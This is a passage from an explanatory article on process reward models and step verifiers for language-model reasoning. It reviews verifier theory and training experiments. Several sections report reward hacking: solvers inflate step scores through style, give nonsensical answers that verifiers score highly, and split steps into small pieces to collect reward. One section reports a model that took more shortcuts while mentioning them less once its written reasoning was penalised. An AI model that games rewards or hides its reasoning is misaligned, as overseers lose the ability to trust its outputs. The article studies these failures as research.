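U is how uncertain the outcome is before the model starts writing. E depends on how often the final verdict is wrong. L is how uncertain the outcome would still be to someone who knew which steps were correct. If U is 1 bit, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (which makes E 0.47 bits) and L is 0.2 bits, the analysis must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. This minimum is lower when many right answers follow wrong steps, because L is then larger.

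Training helps much more when the model writes out its analysis. Fan and colleagues found that training raised the F1 of a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning and by 0.7 points when it output only labels.

This training improved error finding by 25 points, but it improved answer selection much less. With prompting alone, Qwen3-4B-Thinking picked a right answer from eight solutions 72.8% of the time, and training raised this only to 73.3%. The maximum possible was 78.1%, because some questions had no right answer among the eight.

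During training with this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise bad solutions without finding their errors. Someone who monitored only the whole-solution verdicts would have missed the decline.

Gains were smaller on records of AI agents using tools. Training three models this way raised their accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the best model reached 49.1%. One reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action. Each step it did take could be fine, so a verifier would have to look at the whole record to notice what was missing.

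## Can a model learn to satisfy the verifier without reasoning better?

Yes, because a verifier's measured accuracy applies only to solutions like those in its test set, and a solver that searches or trains for high scores will produce different ones. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of flawed solutions, and a solver that can't solve a problem keeps submitting attempts until one passes. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 flawed attempts will pass (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Best-of-N selection has a milder version of this problem, while training makes it worse because rewarding a solver for a flawed solution makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

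### What a learned verifier can guarantee

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) analyse this question mathematically in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (earlier titled *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). Their verifier takes the problem and the steps so far, and outputs "yes" if the latest step is a legitimate inference. The first "no" marks the first error. They treat learning as picking a verifier from a set H of candidates, and assume that one candidate is perfect.

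They define three kinds of reliable verifier. The table shows what each needs and guarantees, for a million candidates and a 99% chance that learning succeeds.

| Verifier | Training data | Guarantee | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Solutions with the first error marked | Judges 99% of new solutions from the same source correctly | About 1,840 solutions |
| Trustable, few correct solutions per problem | Problems with all their correct solutions | On 99% of problems, accepts every correct solution and nothing else | About 1,840 problems |
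| Trustable, many correct solutions per problem | One random correct solution per problem | Never accepts a flawed solution, and on 99% of problems accepts at least 90% of correct ones | Up to 693 million solutions |

The first two figures come from the same formula, where ε is the permitted error rate and δ the permitted chance that learning fails:

examples needed = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The formula grows slowly with the number of candidates because a bad candidate rarely matches every label in a large training set. If a candidate errs on more than a fraction ε of solutions, the probability that it matches all m training labels is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ.

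The simple guarantee fails once the solver revises its solutions in response to the verifier. If the verifier rejects step 5, the solver can rewrite that step, and the new solution no longer comes from the same source as the training examples. The trustable guarantees hold for any solution, however the solver found it, as long as the problems come from the same source as the training problems.

For the second kind of verifier, this protection requires a finite list of possible steps, because software creates the flawed examples by replacing each correct step with every other possible step. The verifier also rejects any valid solution missing from the reference set. If each problem has only one reference solution, one could solve the problem by trying possible steps until the verifier accepts one, then doing the same for the next step. A verifier this strong is therefore about as hard to build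 as a solver, at least when the list of possible steps is short.

The third kind learns only from correct solutions. It keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all of them, and passes a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect candidate is always among them, so no flawed solution can pass. But the data needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Suppose a problem has a million kinds of solution and all but one are correct. The examples never include the bad kind, so the learner can't distinguish it from correct kinds it hasn't seen yet.

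Some sets of candidates are much easier to learn from. If each candidate permits a different subset of 20 axioms, there are about a million candidates, but the learner can just permit the axioms it has seen in correct solutions. The data needed then grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates.

None of these guarantees covers current process reward models. Their labels contain errors, ordinary language has no short list of possible steps, and nobody knows whether a network could learn a perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues also assume that each step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps alone. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a follow-up about verifiers that learn during use, makes the same assumption. The theory still helps explain why a verifier that scores well on a fixed test such as *ProcessBench* may be less reliable against a solver that adapts.

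### Step scores as a training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. A model is reward hacking when it earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what its developers wanted.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, but dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek said that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. It also said that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that the scoring model needs retraining. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a separate learned reward for helpfulness, which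 made the model worse at complex reasoning.

The first two reasons fit the fact that researchers disagree widely about where steps begin, and annotators about which steps are wrong. "Inevitably" is too strong, given later successes, but several experiments that relied heavily on step scores did go wrong in the way DeepSeek describes.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using a process reward model's scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while the share of right answers stayed below 4%, and 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style. Low accuracy on AIME problems is unsurprising for a model this small, but the verifier gave almost perfect scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong.

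The same thing can happen after real progress. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's success rate at first rose along with its step scores, then fell while the scores kept rising. The paper suggests that the 10,000 agent attempts used to train the verifier were too few, or that the agent's behaviour had drifted too far from them.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a much cruder form of hacking, in which a solver trained against a verifier can learn to give empty or nonsensical answers that the verifier scores highly. This form of hacking disappeared when the researchers trained the verifier the same way but replaced the labels in PRM800K with labels from their own unsupervised verifier, so patterns in the original labels seem to have caused it. The solver still learned to hack the unsupervised verifier, but took substantially longer to do so.

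### VeriGate: using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Many developers train with GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every solution is wrong, because all the rewards are equal. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer (0.95⁸).

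*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the answers alone, and if every answer is right, the step scores stay off.

When the scores are in use, each step gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps. Steps scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so an early step earns more if good steps follow it. Training then compares each total with the average for the group:

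advantage = (step's total − group average) / group standard deviation

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, has no effect. They say this protects against a style that raises all scores equally. But the proof covers a constant added to the totals, not to the individual step scores. Adding 0.1 to each step score would raise the first total in a ten-step solution by 1.0 and the last by 0.1. Longer solutions could also get higher totals simply because they have more steps.

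They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with different rewards. The table shows the percentage of right answers on two of their six tests and the average across all six.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, ordinary GRPO | 71.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Right answers, improved GRPO (Dr.GRPO) | 71.8 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
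| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.0 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

The gate provides most of the benefit. Adding it to the plain product of step scores raised the average from 10.0% to 26.7%, about a point below the full method. The gain over training on answers alone is modest, at 3.0 points over ordinary GRPO and 1.2 over the improved version. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 1.6 points. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, so an increase from 6.7% to 10.0% on AIME (one more question out of 30) counts as about 50%.

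To look for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues scored solutions with the Qwen verifier, which was used in training, and the Math-Shepherd verifier, which was not. The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the Qwen verifier and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. These scores are good evidence that the first model had learned the quirks of the Qwen verifier. They are weaker evidence that VeriGate improved reasoning, because Math-Shepherd's verifier is poor at finding errors and both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time.

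### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a verifier only to locate the first error in solutions with wrong answers. A solution with a right answer gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one good step before the error, and these steps made up 34% of the solution on average.

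Their first version led to a new kind of hacking, in which the solver learned to split its work into many small steps. The solver labels its own steps ("Step 1", "Step 2"), so it can split a long step that contains an error near the end and still earn a reward for most of the text. The team reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of the good text, equal in length to the question. They acknowledge that the method still depends on labels that the solver controls.

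The next table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. The middle column comes from an earlier method that adds the average step score to the reward for a right answer.

| Solver | Right answers only | Plus average step score | Plus reward before first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

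Both methods use step scores alongside answers, but only one helped, possibly because a solver can keep raising an average score through small changes in style. Such changes have less to gain when the verifier makes a yes-or-no decision about each step.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists other ways of combining step scores with outcome rewards. PURE gives credit according to the worst step and adds a small reward for the outcome. Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks, rewards reasoning only if the program works. VeriGate, by contrast, uses step scores only when every attempt has failed. Posterior-GRPO is harder to exploit with well-written nonsense, but it doesn't help on problems the solver never gets right.

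### What the solver doesn't write down

All these methods judge a model's written steps, which may leave out the internal computation that determined its answer. A model that had memorised 476 dollars as the answer to the ticket problem could still write a correct derivation, and a step verifier would rightly pass every line.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a reward without properly doing the task. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

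If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen slightly, from 89 to 80.

In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

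Rewards for relevance or consistency could create a similar incentive for models to hide their reasoning, though the run didn't test them. Suppose a model writes that a program's tests cover only three inputs and that it will exploit this. A relevance verifier might mark that remark as off-topic, so the model could raise its score by leaving it out. A consistency verifier that penalises the later of two conflicting steps gives a model a reason not to admit a mistake. Training a model on such scores makes a high score weaker evidence that the reasoning behind its answer was relevant or consistent.

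Arithmetic checks seem less risky in this respect, since a model gains little by hiding a correct calculation. It could still avoid the check by writing fewer equations, or inflate its score by adding trivial ones.

### Evidence that step rewards can help

Training only on answers can also damage the written reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess puzzles, where a program can check many of a model's claims. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples in a fixed format that compares several moves, estimates the chance of winning after each and names the best. They then trained the models either on the quality of the chosen move alone or with an additional reward for claims that matched the rules and a chess engine's analysis. During training, the additional reward shifted its weight towards the kinds of claim the model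 still got wrong.

| Model and training | Best move found | Choice matches the model's own analysis | Average error in stated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31 points |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45 points |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 97.8% | 22 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 35 points |
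| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move reward | 54.1% | 31.2% | 73 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 98.5% | 29 points |

After training on moves alone, the Llama model chose a move other than the one its own analysis rated highest in 69% of positions, so its written analysis wasn't determining most of its choices. Rewarding the claims fixed this without making its moves worse.

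The results on GSM8K were similar. With Qwen3-0.6B, adding rewards for correct arithmetic and consistency to the reward for right answers raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of solutions whose final answer matched their own reasoning from 62.1% to 88.9%. Final-answer accuracy barely changed, rising from 76.0% to 76.3%. The paper's abstract says that training on answers alone made arithmetic worse, but its results show that arithmetic improved slightly over fine-tuning, from 63.8% to 65.8%, and that only consistency fell.

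These experiments give stronger evidence of improved reasoning than of improved answers. *Save the Good Prefix*, in contrast, reports more correct answers but does not separately test whether the reasoning was sound. Rewarding sound reasoning did improve answers in the *PRIME* experiment, so the two goals can support each other.

Kim and colleagues measured most of the improvement with the same kinds of check that they used as rewards. Reward hacking is less of a concern here than it would normally be, because a program compares claims with a chess engine or recalculates them, so fluent writing can't help a false equation pass. Three language models also judged the chess reasoning and preferred the reasoning of models trained with claim rewards, even when the models being compared were equally good at finding moves. Relevance improved less than clarity or completeness. However, the comparison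 models hadn't learned the fixed format, so the judges may partly have preferred tidier writing.

The consistency results are harder to interpret. A model would pass the consistency check whether it chose its move by comparing its estimates or chose first and then wrote estimates that fit. The estimates also became more accurate, so the model wasn't simply inventing numbers to justify its choice, but we can't tell from the written analysis whether the estimates or the choice came first.
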